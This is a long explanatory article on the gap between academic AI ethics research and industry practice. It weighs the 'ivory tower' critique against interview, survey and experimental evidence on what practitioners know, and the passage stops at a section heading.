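# The gap between AI ethics research and industry practice: the "ivory tower" critique and how practitioners judge ethics claims

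## AI ethics researchers, practitioners and the evidence about them

AI ethics research is published work, mostly academic, on the harms, values and duties involved in building and using artificial intelligence. Some of it is measurement, such as how often a lending model errs for different groups of borrowers, and some is closer to political philosophy. Practitioners are the people in a position to act on it because their jobs shape AI products. They include engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers. Many say that the research comes from an "ivory tower" and is too abstract, or too far from engineering, to help with their decisions. Since about 2019, researchers have been asking practitioners, mostly in interviews, how they handle ethical questions at work. The answers are the main evidence on whether the complaint is fair.

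### Who publishes and who builds

The field's best-known venue is FAccT, the yearly ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. FAccT (2026) reported 985 submissions, a record, and 325 acceptances. Evaluation was the self-reported main subject of 115 accepted papers, and people's experiences of AI systems were the main subject of another 78. Only 30 papers were listed under "normative foundations", the category that best fits philosophy, and only 32 under system development and deployment, the category closest to an engineer's daily work.

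Many more papers appear elsewhere, often under the label responsible AI (RAI), the industry's usual term for work to make AI systems fair, transparent, safe and accountable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 1,521 RAI papers at six conferences in 2025, up from 1,278 the year before. They made up about 8% of the papers at each of the big general AI conferences. The count is rough because it relies on keywords, which missed about a third of FAccT's own papers. Journals such as *AI & Society* and *Big Data & Society* publish more.

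Company laboratories also publish research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared corporate and academic papers and found that 67 corporate papers (4%) and 217 academic papers (6%) were on high-risk uses of AI.

Some people therefore belong to both groups, as do many RAI specialists, practitioners whose main job is ethics or responsible AI work inside a company. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, and five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research. The overlap makes some researchers uneasy. In the survey for *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), people affiliated with the conference wanted it to be more open about its relationships with industry and also wanted researchers to work more closely with practitioners.

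### The three parts of an ethics claim

An ethics claim is a statement that a system causes a harm, that the harm matters morally, or that something should be done about it. People often make all three statements together. Suppose a company screens job applications with a model that rejects more women than men.

The model's higher rejection rate for women is a factual finding. Anyone with the model's outputs and the applicants' genders can check it, and can argue about whether the sample was large enough. Saying that the difference wrongs the women is a moral judgement, which can't be settled by measurement alone. Someone who thinks the company owes equal chances only to equally qualified applicants may not mind a difference that disappears after accounting for qualifications. Someone else may reply that the qualifications themselves reflect earlier discrimination. Saying that the company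 should retrain or scrap the model is a recommendation, which requires further facts, such as what a fix would cost and how many women the human recruiters would reject in the model's place.

Arguments about AI bias can change managers' support for adopting an algorithm, even when the facts about it stay the same. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) gave roughly 500 Americans with management experience two short business cases, one about hiring and one about lending. Each case ended by disclosing a gender imbalance in the algorithm's behaviour. Before judging their second case, a random third of the managers read an essay arguing that nobody can fully remove bias from AI, a third read one arguing that a flawed algorithm may still beat human judgement, and the rest read nothing. Neither essay contained any new facts about the algorithm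 in the case. Compared with no essay, the first lowered support for adopting the algorithm by 0.28 standard deviations, and the second raised it by 0.19.

These effects are modest, and they come from people on an online panel making decisions about imaginary companies. Managers who read the pessimistic essay expected more lawsuits and bad publicity, so they may have been more worried about the company than about the applicants. Those who abandoned the algorithm were also choosing the larger disparity, because the human process was more unequal in the real data behind the cases.

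The three-way split may not describe how people actually reason. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. They argue that choices about evidence involve ethical judgements from the start. For example, some features of escort advertisements that developers treat as signs of trafficking also occur in consensual sex work, so choosing them as indicators is both a technical decision about data and a decision about whom the police will look at. The hiring case has the same problem, because somebody has to define "qualified" before anyone can compare qualified men with qualified women. Separating the three parts still helps to locate a disagreement. An engineer who says "I don't buy it" may be rejecting the numbers, the ethics or the remedy, and each calls for a different reply.

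### Two gaps

Writers on this subject use the word "gap" for two things. The principles-to-practice gap is the difference between the values a company states, such as fairness, and what it does in development. By 2019 more than 20 firms had published principles or similar documents on responsible AI, according to Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*. Google's, for instance, included "Avoid creating or reinforcing AI bias", which leaves an engineer to work out what counts as bias and how much is too much. Schiff and colleagues offer five explanations for the gap:

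- AI's effects are complex.
- Nobody is sure who is accountable for them.
- Engineers and social scientists frame problems differently.
- There are too many tools, with too little guidance.
- Organisations' own processes and norms get in the way.

A harsher explanation is ethics washing, where a company adopts the language or forms of ethics for the sake of its reputation without changing its conduct. Schiff and colleagues accept that some companies may do this, but they prefer a more charitable explanation because a company consists of many people with competing aims.

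The research-to-practice gap is the difference between what researchers publish and what practitioners know and use. In an early study of this gap, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed another 267. They compared the problems that product teams faced with the solutions in the fairness literature and found that some matched and others did not. Complaints about the gap between research and practice are older than AI ethics. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) cites interviews in which designers described academic papers on human-computer interaction as hard to find, hard to read and not actionable.

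Research reaches product teams more often through responsible AI (RAI) interventions than through papers. These interventions are policies, processes or software tools meant to change how AI is built. A fairness toolkit, for example, is software that measures, and sometimes reduces, differences in a model's results between groups. A model card is a short standard document in which developers state what a model is for, how they tested it and where it performs badly.

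Either gap can exist without the other. The hiring company might promise fairness and employ engineers who know the fairness literature well. If they run a toolkit and report that the model rejects more women, but their managers launch it anyway to meet a deadline, the company has broken its promise even though the research reached its engineers. A rival might make the same promise but employ nobody who has read a FAccT paper. If its lawyers compare rejection rates because they worry about discrimination law, and the company fixes the model before launch, it has kept its promise without using the research. A company that never promised anything has no principles-to-practice gap, however badly its model treats women, so the absence of that gap doesn't show that a company behaves well.

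In companies, the difficulty of applying academic research to real systems often occurs alongside conflicting incentives between product teams and ethics teams. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) lists both among the obstacles that earlier studies report. Better-written papers might make the research easier to apply but would do little about the incentives.

Some researchers reject the metaphor of a gap. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, spent time with three startups that were working on their principles and practices. The metaphor implies two separate, fixed sides and movement in only one direction between them, but these companies revised their principles as they worked. The objection is fair for organisations still deciding on their principles, but weaker where a company has published a principle and its product plainly breaks it.

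### What interviews, surveys and experiments can establish

Interviews can reveal how a decision unfolded, what reasons people give for it, and problems nobody thought to ask about. But a handful of interviews cannot show what percentage of a profession shares a view or experience. Do-Ngoc and Carmel acknowledge this limit. They recruited six of their 14 participants through professional contacts and five through referrals from other interviewees, and they do not treat anyone as representative of a profession. If twelve of 14 such participants mention a problem, researchers can conclude little more than that it exists.

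Surveys can show how common an opinion is in a group if the respondents resemble that group. In the survey of business leaders that Stanford HAI ran with McKinsey, 59% named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI in 2025, while only 14% named lack of executive support. Business leaders may be less likely than their employees to notice a lack of executive support, so a survey of employees might find a higher figure.

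In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested whether interventions change what engineers build. They randomly assigned about 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them in a university bootcamp and the rest freelancers, to four groups. Each engineer had to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of biographical details that appear on a job application. The control group received training data from an unrepresentative sample of the population, while a second group received representative data. The other two groups received the unrepresentative data along with either a reminder that algorithms can be biased or the same reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for the sampling problem.

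Biased predictions came mostly from the biased data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but changed their bias little. The short paper was the part of the experiment that most resembled giving engineers published research. Engineers who understood it reduced bias, but most did not understand it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. An interviewer could easily have missed this, since an engineer who misapplied the advice might sincerely report that it had helped.

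The experiment has weaknesses. Understanding of the paper was not randomly assigned, so the engineers who understood it may simply have been better engineers. For most participants, the task was also graded homework, with no customers or launch date.

### The review of 161 studies

Deng and colleagues started from 45 papers they already knew and searched four computer science databases by keyword. They then ran narrower searches in databases for other disciplines and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed studies that collected evidence from industry practitioners about AI work, and dropped papers that only presented a tool. The remaining 161 papers date from 2019 to August 2025. Two are from 2019 and 49 are from 2024, the most of any year.

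| Method | Studies using it | Average participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Contextual inquiry (observing and questioning people at work) | 3 | not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | not given |

Of the 26 workshop studies, 18 also used interviews. Neither of the two experiments described above is in the review's reference list, so its count of two experiments is too low if studies of bootcamp students and online-panel managers are included. Even with those studies added, experiments are very rare.

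Academics contributed to 87% of the papers and industry researchers to about 20%. The participants came mostly from a few rich countries. By one count in the review, 130 of the 161 papers included people from the United States, 62 included people from the United Kingdom or Europe, and nine included people from Asia. The review also gives the American share as 38% and doesn't reconcile the two figures, but the United States ranks first on both. Stanford HAI credits China with 812 responsible AI papers in 2025 and the United States with 394, so the evidence about practice includes very few practitioners from one of the main centres of this research.

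Deng and colleagues conclude that practitioners' awareness has grown while training, suitable tools and company support lag behind. That conclusion rests largely on self-report, so practitioners may overstate their own concern, or blame their employer for not supporting work they would not have done anyway. People who agree to an hour's interview about responsible AI are also likely to care about it more than their colleagues do.

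When the review reports that more than 120 of its 161 papers mention a problem, it counts a paper whether two of its interviewees raised the problem or all of them did. The keyword search also looked for abstracts containing "practices", "perceptions", "needs" or "challenges", and two of those words favour papers about what is going wrong. The reported problems can still be real, but for these reasons "120 of 161" is a poor estimate of how many practitioners face them.

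Most of the studies concern older predictive systems, such as models that score or classify people. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how far the findings apply to generative AI, where a product team often builds on another company's model and cannot inspect its training data. They suggest that future researchers study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because the fast pace and high stakes there may create problems unlike those at more established technology companies. They recommend that researchers spend long periods inside companies watching teams work, but concede that few can get such access.

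## What the "ivory tower" critique claims

### Silent academics and unaccountable experts

Critics have used the phrase "ivory tower" for different faults. *The Ivory Tower Can't Keep Ignoring Tech*, a New York Times opinion article by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil (2017), used it to criticize academics for their silence about technology. Academics had been "asleep at the wheel", she wrote, and had left lobbyists and former academics to explain algorithms to lawmakers. She wanted academics to study, for example, hiring algorithms that seemed to filter out people with mental health disorders. But technology companies kept the necessary data private and hired away the academics who best understood their methods. Universities offered very few permanent jobs in algorithmic accountability, and O'Neil thought the subject had no field of its own.

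O'Neil valued academia's separation from industry because it protects people who criticise powerful companies, but she complained that too few academics were using that protection. She did not discuss in the article whether engineers can use what academics write.

Scholars soon objected. The executive director of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence replied in a New York Times letter, *The Study of Technology* (2017), that scholars had been studying these issues for decades, in fields from applied ethics to computer science. Chopra (2017), in *Contra Cathy O'Neil, The 'Ivory Tower' Does Not 'Ignore Tech'*, pointed to science and technology studies, the field that examines how science, technology and society shape one another. He added that most computer science departments now required a computer ethics class, and that he had designed one at Brooklyn College.

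The replies were right that people were already doing the work, and O'Neil's claim that the field was missing would be hard to repeat now that FAccT has received 985 submissions in 2026. The replies did less to answer her other points. A field can be decades old and still have few permanent jobs, little access to company data and no attention from lawmakers. Chopra also recommended the critical theorists Herbert Marcuse and Max Horkheimer, which probably didn't reassure engineers who already found the subject too abstract.

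Six years later, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the phrase against experts in general in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He listed the ivory tower among his enemies and described it as a "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview", full of abstract theories and insulated from the consequences of its mistakes. In a separate passage, he listed "tech ethics", "sustainability" and "risk management" among the names for a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. He did not say that tech ethics comes from the ivory tower, and he did not discuss any AI ethics research.

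The manifesto does contain the start of an argument for distrusting distant experts. Andreessen borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that the people closest to the buyer have information central planners lack. If that holds for AI, product teams know things about their systems and customers that a university ethicist doesn't. But the people a hiring model rejects also know things that the team selling it doesn't, so the same idea is a reason to consult them.

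### Complaints from inside the field

AI ethics researchers have made more specific complaints, many about principles and guidelines. Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) examined 21 major guidelines and called them relatively ineffective, partly because ethics has no means of enforcement. Hagendorff thought this weakness was also part of the guidelines' appeal to companies, because it makes ethics washing easy.

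Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) explains the problem by comparing AI development with medicine, where principles have worked better. Doctors have a fiduciary duty to put their patients' interests first, but AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. They also lack medicine's long professional history and its proven methods for turning principles into practice. Nor do they face the same legal and professional accountability, since a software engineer who ignores a fairness principle won't lose a licence to practise.

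The bluntest version of the critique is Munn's *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), which targets ethical principles rather than AI ethics as a whole. Munn calls the principles meaningless, because people dispute them or cannot apply them; isolated, because industry and technical education largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences and they follow corporate agendas. The first criticism concerns what the principles say, while the other two are mostly about the companies and schools around them.

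Defenders of guidelines accept some of this criticism but reply that authors can fix the faults, and that some newer guidelines already do. This answers the charge that guidelines are vague better than the charge that they are unenforceable, since clearer wording doesn't make a company obey. Schomäcker and colleagues make a broader defence, which appears in the University of Bayreuth's *AI Ethics Under Scrutiny* (2026). They separate three aims of AI ethics (producing knowledge, communicating it and applying it) and argue that weak guidelines do not discredit research or teaching. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) similarly warns that critics can judge one kind of AI ethics by the goals of another. Both points are fair. The failure of guidelines is poor evidence against the research, especially as companies and governments wrote many of the guidelines, but that doesn't show the research is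 good.

Other insiders criticise the research itself. *Ideal theory in AI ethics* (2020) faults researchers for "ideal theory", which roughly means reasoning about how idealised people and institutions should behave while neglecting actual ones. It also questions how far the field's academic success has coincided with good effects on industry. In *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) wrote that ethics work is "rarely ready to use" because it is often abstract, speculative and intricate. They still value abstract debate because it slowly builds a basis for governance and regulation, but they think someone then has to turn it into tools for particular industries.

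### The argument step by step

Together these complaints suggest an argument that a practitioner might give for ignoring AI ethics research:

1. Practitioners mostly do not know or use the research.
2. What does reach them does not fit the decisions they make.
3. The cause is researchers' distance from engineering.
4. So the research is at fault, and practitioners may reasonably discount it.

*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a case study, contains one of the plainest statements of premise 1. It concludes that developers were unaware of the academic discussion. It calls for practical tools, and for researchers to agree on their concepts so that the tools have a stable basis, but it does not blame the research for being remote. The other critics also accept only some of the argument's steps.

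| Critic | 1. Little known or used | 2. Poor fit | 3. Distance is the cause | 4. At fault, may be discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neil | Not discussed | Not discussed | Partly: academics lack company data | No: wants more research |
| Andreessen | Not discussed | Yes, of experts in general | Yes, of experts in general | Goes further: opposes tech ethics itself |
| *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* | Yes | Partly: developers lack methods | Not claimed | No: wants better tools |
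| Mittelstadt | Not discussed | Partly: no proven methods for applying principles | No: AI development lacks duties and accountability | Not claimed |
| Munn | Yes, of ethics in general | Yes, of principles | Not claimed: blames industry, education and the principles | Yes, but of principles only |
| Hladikova and colleagues | Yes, of principles and tools | Yes | Partly: guidance seems external to the field it is for | No: want tools for each industry |

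None of them contains the whole argument. Premise 3 has the least support, although it is the one that makes the phrase "ivory tower" apt. *Ideal theory in AI ethics* comes close to it by blaming how researchers theorise, but someone working at Google could theorise in the same way.

Without premise 3, the conclusion doesn't follow. Take the company whose hiring model rejects more women than men, and suppose premises 1 and 2 are both true there. Its engineers have never read a FAccT paper, so we can't judge the research by their failure to use it. Then a manager forwards them a paper, and it doesn't help them choose the score below which the model rejects an applicant. The paper may be too vague to use. It may instead be about whether to screen applicants with a model at all, which is an executive's decision. Or it may contain a usable fix that the engineers have no time to build before launch.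 The engineers would report a poor fit in all three cases, but the paper is clearly at fault only in the first.

Even if premise 3 is true, it supports only part of the conclusion. A researcher who has never shipped a product may well be wrong about how long a fix takes, so an engineer has good reason to doubt that part of an ethics claim. But the engineer can check the difference in rejection rates by rerunning the numbers, and the researcher's reasons for calling that difference unfair don't depend on having worked as an engineer.

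"Discount" could also mean "read less of". An engineer who has found ten papers useless can reasonably skip the eleventh. Premise 2 alone justifies that, even if no one is at fault. But not having read a paper is no reason to tell a colleague that it's wrong, and the company still needs some other way to find out whether its model treats women unfairly.

It is also unclear how many practitioners reach step 4. Hladikova and colleagues emailed a survey to 40 autonomous-driving companies in January 2024 and received nine responses. The respondents were somewhat neutral about AI ethics and the people who research it. But nine responses are very weak evidence about an industry, and people who didn't reply may be more dismissive than those who did.

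### Complaints that are easy to confuse with it

Some critics think that AI ethics is unnecessary or harmful, however good the research. They differ from people with the ivory tower complaint in what would satisfy them. An engineer who finds the papers too abstract should welcome one with worked examples and code, but Andreessen probably would not. He believes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, so he might think a more usable ethics paper would only make things worse. However, he is less hostile to ethics in his business dealings than in his manifesto. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) points out that his firm has a written code of ethics, and that he serves on the board of Meta, which employs many people in trust and safety.

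Another possible reason to discount the field is bias, which is a separate problem from its distance from industry. Königs (2026) argues that the way the field produces its literature makes it one-sidedly gloomy, and that readers should therefore doubt its pessimism. If that's right, they should be wary of a gloomy paper even if its author is an engineer with twenty years in industry.

The opposite complaint is that AI ethics is too close to industry. The University of Bayreuth release mentions one version, that AI ethics helps powerful companies avoid regulation. The remedies for the two complaints conflict. Researchers who are too remote should spend time with product teams, but that could make matters worse if they are too dependent on companies. Both complaints can still be true of the same person. O'Neil described academics who could not see the companies' data but were waiting for the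 companies to hire them.

### Whether "gap" is the right picture

In the four-step argument, AI ethics is produced outside a company and then fails to enter it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel reject a similar view of the principles-to-practice gap. Like Ruster and Davis, they argue that people work out what their principles mean as they build things. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed people in anti-trafficking work, where nearly everyone shares a moral purpose and profit is a less obvious explanation for neglecting ethics. Their interviewees still disagreed sharply about what responsible work required.

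Do-Ngoc and Carmel trace each concern through four moments. The first, which they call perception, is whether a person notices an ethical problem at all. One interviewee, A, looked for signs of trafficking in visa categories, travel histories and financial records. When asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, A had little to say and seemed to have no ready way of thinking about the worry, though A did not dismiss it or defend profiling.

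In the next moment, judgement, people decide how much a concern matters. E, who worked with dark-web intelligence, put detecting exploitation above privacy and would use personal data "regardless of any repercussions". K, who built tools for police and border agencies, thought identifying individuals made a system far riskier and accepted weaker investigations to avoid this.

"Situated action" follows judgement and depends on whether people have the authority and resources to do what they think is right. D, who was building a prototype to detect forced labour at sea, wanted to spend time with the people who would use it, but D's fellowship provided neither the money nor the connections. L, a developer, thought the ethics of a tool were the responsibility of whoever applied it.

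The last moment, socio-technical materialisation, concerns whether a decision becomes part of the system and stays there. N's organisation ran a chatbot for people who might be victims and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore had a quick-exit button and no user accounts, and it reset after two hours of inactivity. By contrast, F described well-intentioned tools that nobody continued after staff left.

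Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that people with the same broad aim disagreed so much because their institutions and professions had taught them to look for different harms. N thought data that could identify someone might lead an abuser to a victim, while E thought the same kind of data might lead an investigator to an abuser. Institutions don't explain every disagreement, since K and E both did investigative work and still disagreed about privacy. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that K's academic training may explain this difference.

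This account weakens the ivory tower argument in two ways. First, A might have found a good paper on profiling irrelevant because of A's training or job, but a survey would have counted that as a poor fit. Second, distance from industry was sometimes an advantage. B's team, which made a screening tool for workers, decided not to collect photographs because of the risk to those workers, although frontline staff were in favour. B credited the team's fieldwork and repeated revisions to the "luxury of time" at a research institute.

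But the study still describes a gap between principle and practice in the ordinary sense, since D knew what responsible development required and could not do it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel also tabulate the points at which concerns get lost, so they have replaced one large gap with several smaller ones. Separating them is still useful because they have different remedies. Ethics training might help A notice profiling, for example, but it would not fund D's fieldwork.

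Fourteen interviews in one field are enough to refute the idea that people who share a moral purpose will agree on what to build, since a few clear disagreements suffice. They cannot show how often a concern disappears at each moment, or whether perception matters more than money. The explanation based on institutions and professions is also less certain than the disagreements themselves, because with so few people from each kind of organisation, there is no good way to separate the effect of K's training from K's personality. The researchers also relied on interviewees' accounts and did not watch any systems being built, so an interviewee could have made a hurried compromise sound like a considered judgement.

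Anti-trafficking work is unusual, too. The victims are hidden, experts dispute what counts as trafficking, and a mistake can send the police to the wrong person. Disagreements about evidence may be rarer in a company that ranks advertisements, where engineers can see most of what they measure. Commercial pressure still appeared in the study. H, who worked on software for assessing companies' supply chains, said that "we still need to drive revenue first".

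## Do practitioners know the research?

Premise 1 of the ivory tower argument is that practitioners mostly do not know or use AI ethics research. A survey could test this, but "knowing about AI ethics" can mean at least three things. At the company whose hiring model rejects more women than men, one engineer may have heard, perhaps from a news story, that such models can be unfair. Another may know some of the research, such as the proofs that a model generally cannot satisfy several popular definitions of fairness at once. A third may be able to choose a definition that suits the job, measure the model against it and fix what is wrong, which are skills nobody learns from a news story.

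In their review, Deng and colleagues distinguish awareness, knowledge, and attitudes. They use "knowledge" to mean the skills and training to deal with a problem, while "attitudes" covers how much people value responsible AI compared with speed or accuracy. None of these categories covers familiarity with published research, so even the review contains little direct evidence on premise 1.

### Early interviews and a survey

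*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* concluded that developers were unaware of the academic discussion, based on interviews with six people at five companies. The companies ranged in size from fewer than 25 employees to more than 100,000. All six interviewees called ethics useful to their organisation, but all six answered no when asked whether their development practices took it into account. Otherwise, the researchers mostly avoided the word "ethics" and asked practical questions, such as how well the company documented its development process. One chief technology officer also avoided the word, because everyone understands it differently and can decide that it has nothing to do with them.

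The paper reports no test of what anyone had read, so the claim that developers were unaware of the research is an inference. It also doesn't fit the development lead at a healthcare company, who had clearly heard of the discussion but thought it mattered only to Google and a few others, because most AI was not advanced enough to need deep ethical thought. That objection is about relevance and belongs under premise 2.

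The interviewees may not have known the literature well, but they shared some of the researchers' concerns and were already working on them. All six worried about their systems behaving unpredictably, and the healthcare company had removed features to prevent it. Four of the five companies had taken steps to keep track of who decided what during development. But the interviewees thought of harm mainly as physical injury and tended to ignore social and emotional effects.

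The same research group then surveyed a larger sample of 249 people at 211 software companies, 106 of which developed AI (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020, *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*). They had planned to find out how much better AI companies understood AI ethics than other software companies, but the two groups gave similar answers. Of the respondents, 39% skipped a question about liability or said they didn't know, and 51% of companies felt that nobody could misuse their system. Vakkuri and colleagues concluded that ethics guidelines had had no notable effect on practice.

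That is a reasonable conclusion about practice, but it is weaker evidence about what companies know, because a company that had read every guideline and ignored them all would have answered much like one that had never seen any. Guidelines are also not the same as research. And 111 of the companies were Finnish, so the results reflect Finland around 2020 more than the industry as a whole.

### The rise in awareness after 2022

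In the studies from 2019 to 2022 that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until a researcher asked. Some believed their work raised no ethical issues. Privacy was the main exception because of European and Californian law, but developers usually associated it with software in general rather than with AI. More recent studies describe practitioners who can explain why responsible AI matters, including some with no formal responsibility for it.

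The most useful evidence of change comes from Vaast, who in 2023 re-interviewed 26 practitioners first interviewed in 2020. Practitioners with and without much experience of responsible AI work saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue. Since the people were the same, a change in the sample can't explain the result. However, they were describing a shift they perceived around them, which doesn't show that they had learned anything. The first interview may also have made them notice the subject more. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, so by 2023 they could hardly have avoided public arguments about AI.

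Oldfield and colleagues compared their 2024 survey with the answers that Holstein and colleagues published in 2019. A larger share of the 2024 respondents considered fairness important, which Oldfield and colleagues interpreted as "a general move within the practitioner community to prioritize fairness". But they acknowledged that the two studies had different participants and designs. If the later survey attracted more people who already cared about fairness, the share would have risen without anyone changing their mind.

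Neither comparison would be convincing alone, but practitioners in several other interview studies in the review also say they know more about fairness and transparency than when they started working on AI. Awareness has probably risen, though that is weak evidence that anyone reads the research or can apply it.

Deng and colleagues also seem to count some disagreement as low awareness. They cite a study by Di in which American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners were more optimistic and expected it to narrow income differences between regions. Deng and colleagues take the Chinese answers as a sign of low awareness. But someone can understand that a lending model may disadvantage a minority and still expect it to do more good than harm by bringing credit to poor provinces.

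### What three surveys measured

Researchers have also directly asked larger groups what they know about ethics. Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, surveyed practitioners and people who work in law. Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in the Age of AI*, asked practitioners how familiar they were with the subject and how they had come across it. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, looked for characteristics that predict familiarity.

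| Survey | Dates | Respondents | Main figure or finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | September 2021 to April 2022 | 99 people in 20 countries, 29% of them law practitioners | 81.8% agreed that lack of ethical knowledge is a challenge |
| Pant and colleagues | October 2022 to February 2023 | 100 practitioners, 83 of them from the paid survey platform Prolific | 54% called themselves reasonably or very familiar with AI ethics |
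| Baldwin and colleagues | August to September 2024 | 414 people in 43 countries, from Prolific and online forums | Familiarity with AI regulation best predicted familiarity with ethics principles |

Khan and colleagues gave people a list of challenges taken from an earlier literature review and asked whether they agreed with each one. Lack of ethical knowledge came first (81.8%), ahead of the absence of legal frameworks (69.7%) and of monitoring bodies (68.7%). Respondents were giving an opinion about AI ethics in general, and nobody tested their own knowledge, so the 81.8% figure doesn't measure how much they knew. The survey also found that 77% said their organisations considered ethics in their AI work or developed policies on it. More than half of the respondents must have given both answers, which suggests that a company can pay attention to ethics while its staff still feel that people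 don't know enough about it.

The respondents to Pant and colleagues' survey rated their own familiarity with AI ethics, and 71% of them had worked on AI for two years or less. A beginner who has heard of a few principles may be more confident of being "reasonably familiar" with AI ethics than someone who has read fifty papers on fairness. The respondents also picked the principles they were aware of from a list based on the Australian government's AI ethics principles. The published percentages are shares of all the boxes ticked. When these are converted to numbers of people, 64 of the 100 respondents ticked privacy and security, the best-known principle. Only 43 ticked fairness, or at most 55 counting the 12 who ticked a box covering every principle. That is low for people who mostly considered themselves familiar with AI ethics, since fairness is in the name of the field's best-known conference.

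Baldwin and colleagues had the largest sample, but they could not select people by job on Prolific. They selected by industry instead, so some participants did not develop AI. Product managers, requirements analysts and researchers tended to report more familiarity with most principles than other groups. Still, familiarity varied more within roles than between them, so a job title is a poor guide to what someone knows.

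There is less evidence about practitioners' skills. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a 2026 survey by Evans and Maris for AIOLIA, a European project on putting AI ethics into practice. Respondents were more confident in some professional tasks than in others, and had particular trouble turning ethics requirements into design measures. They wanted practical training with realistic cases and concrete tools. The paper gives no sample size or percentages, so it is hard to judge how much weight the finding deserves. The finding also concerns confidence, which does not show whether engineers can choose the right measures.

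Prégent and Grinbaum saw a similar difficulty when they tested their training course in eleven sessions in 2026, mostly with students, ethics reviewers and policymakers. Participants readily raised ethical questions about the scenarios but struggled to turn these into practical measures. Technical experts sometimes fixed on one technical problem and missed the rest. In an exercise about a self-driving taxi that blocks an ambulance outside a hospital, for example, an engineer might go straight to the stopping algorithm and never ask why the remote operator took two minutes to step in. Only one session, with 15 participants, was for working AI researchers and engineers. The trainers kept only informal observations and did not measure what anyone had learned.

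The strongest evidence about skill is still the bootcamp experiment by Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues. Most of the engineers who received a paper on biased data did not understand it, so lack of awareness was not their problem.

When researchers report that practitioners "know", they may mean that practitioners know the ethical risks rather than the research. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes Alessia Vlasceanu's interviews with engineers. Vlasceanu said that "the people I interviewed care and they know". The engineers could identify risks such as unfair automated decisions, but often lacked the power to act on them. An engineer can learn to recognise an unfair decision from experience, without reading research papers.

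### How ethics knowledge reaches practitioners

Pant and colleagues asked people why they were aware of AI ethics, allowing more than one answer. Of the 100 respondents, 63 chose workplace rules and policies, the most common reason, and 54 chose news and media, the second most common. Almost half chose personal interest, almost half chose personal experience, and 17 chose customer complaints. The list had no option for academic research. Respondents could add their own reasons, but only two did, and both wrote about university. The survey therefore can't show how many practitioners read papers, though if many had learned about AI ethics from them, we might expect at least a few to have said so.

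Research can reach engineers through university teaching. When Pant and colleagues asked how well formal education or training had prepared people to build ethics into AI, 23% said very or extremely well, 43% said moderately, and 34% said slightly or not at all. Some respondents also said they had no time to understand ethical principles, let alone apply them.

Deng and colleagues found that practitioners in the United States and United Kingdom, the countries that researchers have studied most, often first learned about responsible AI through company policies and public debate. Some realised that it was important only when their employer began introducing rules. In continental Europe, practitioners more often mentioned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. This probably helps explain why privacy ranked first in all four surveys in the review that compared the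 importance of different principles. Some knowledge also comes from local traditions unrelated to AI research, such as Germany's works councils, which give employees a say in how companies run.

National principles may also shape practitioners' awareness of AI ethics, but one study cited as evidence does not seem to show this. In their review, Deng and colleagues say a 2024 paper by Pant and colleagues found that the Australian government's principles shaped Australian practitioners' awareness. They appear to mean the survey of 100 practitioners, which used the principles as its list of possible answers and did not report them as a source of anyone's awareness. Only nine of its respondents lived in Oceania. The review cites other studies for the claim, so it may still be right.

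Baldwin and colleagues found that people who knew about AI regulation also tended to know about ethics principles. The link was strongest for the EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, the month their survey began. The Act may have taught people about the principles, but people who already follow AI ethics are also more likely to read about a new AI law, and those who exaggerate their familiarity with one will probably exaggerate it with the other. A survey taken at a single time can't distinguish these explanations.

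Practitioners also learn from one another. Baldwin and colleagues summarise interview studies in which developers were mostly aware of ethical issues but had no formal training in dealing with them. These developers often relied on informal advice from colleagues because their companies' guidelines were inadequate. The quality of that advice depends on which colleagues they have. Someone with a doctorate in algorithmic fairness could bring a lot of research into a team that would not show up in a survey of what the other members had read.

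### Research that arrives through a law or a template

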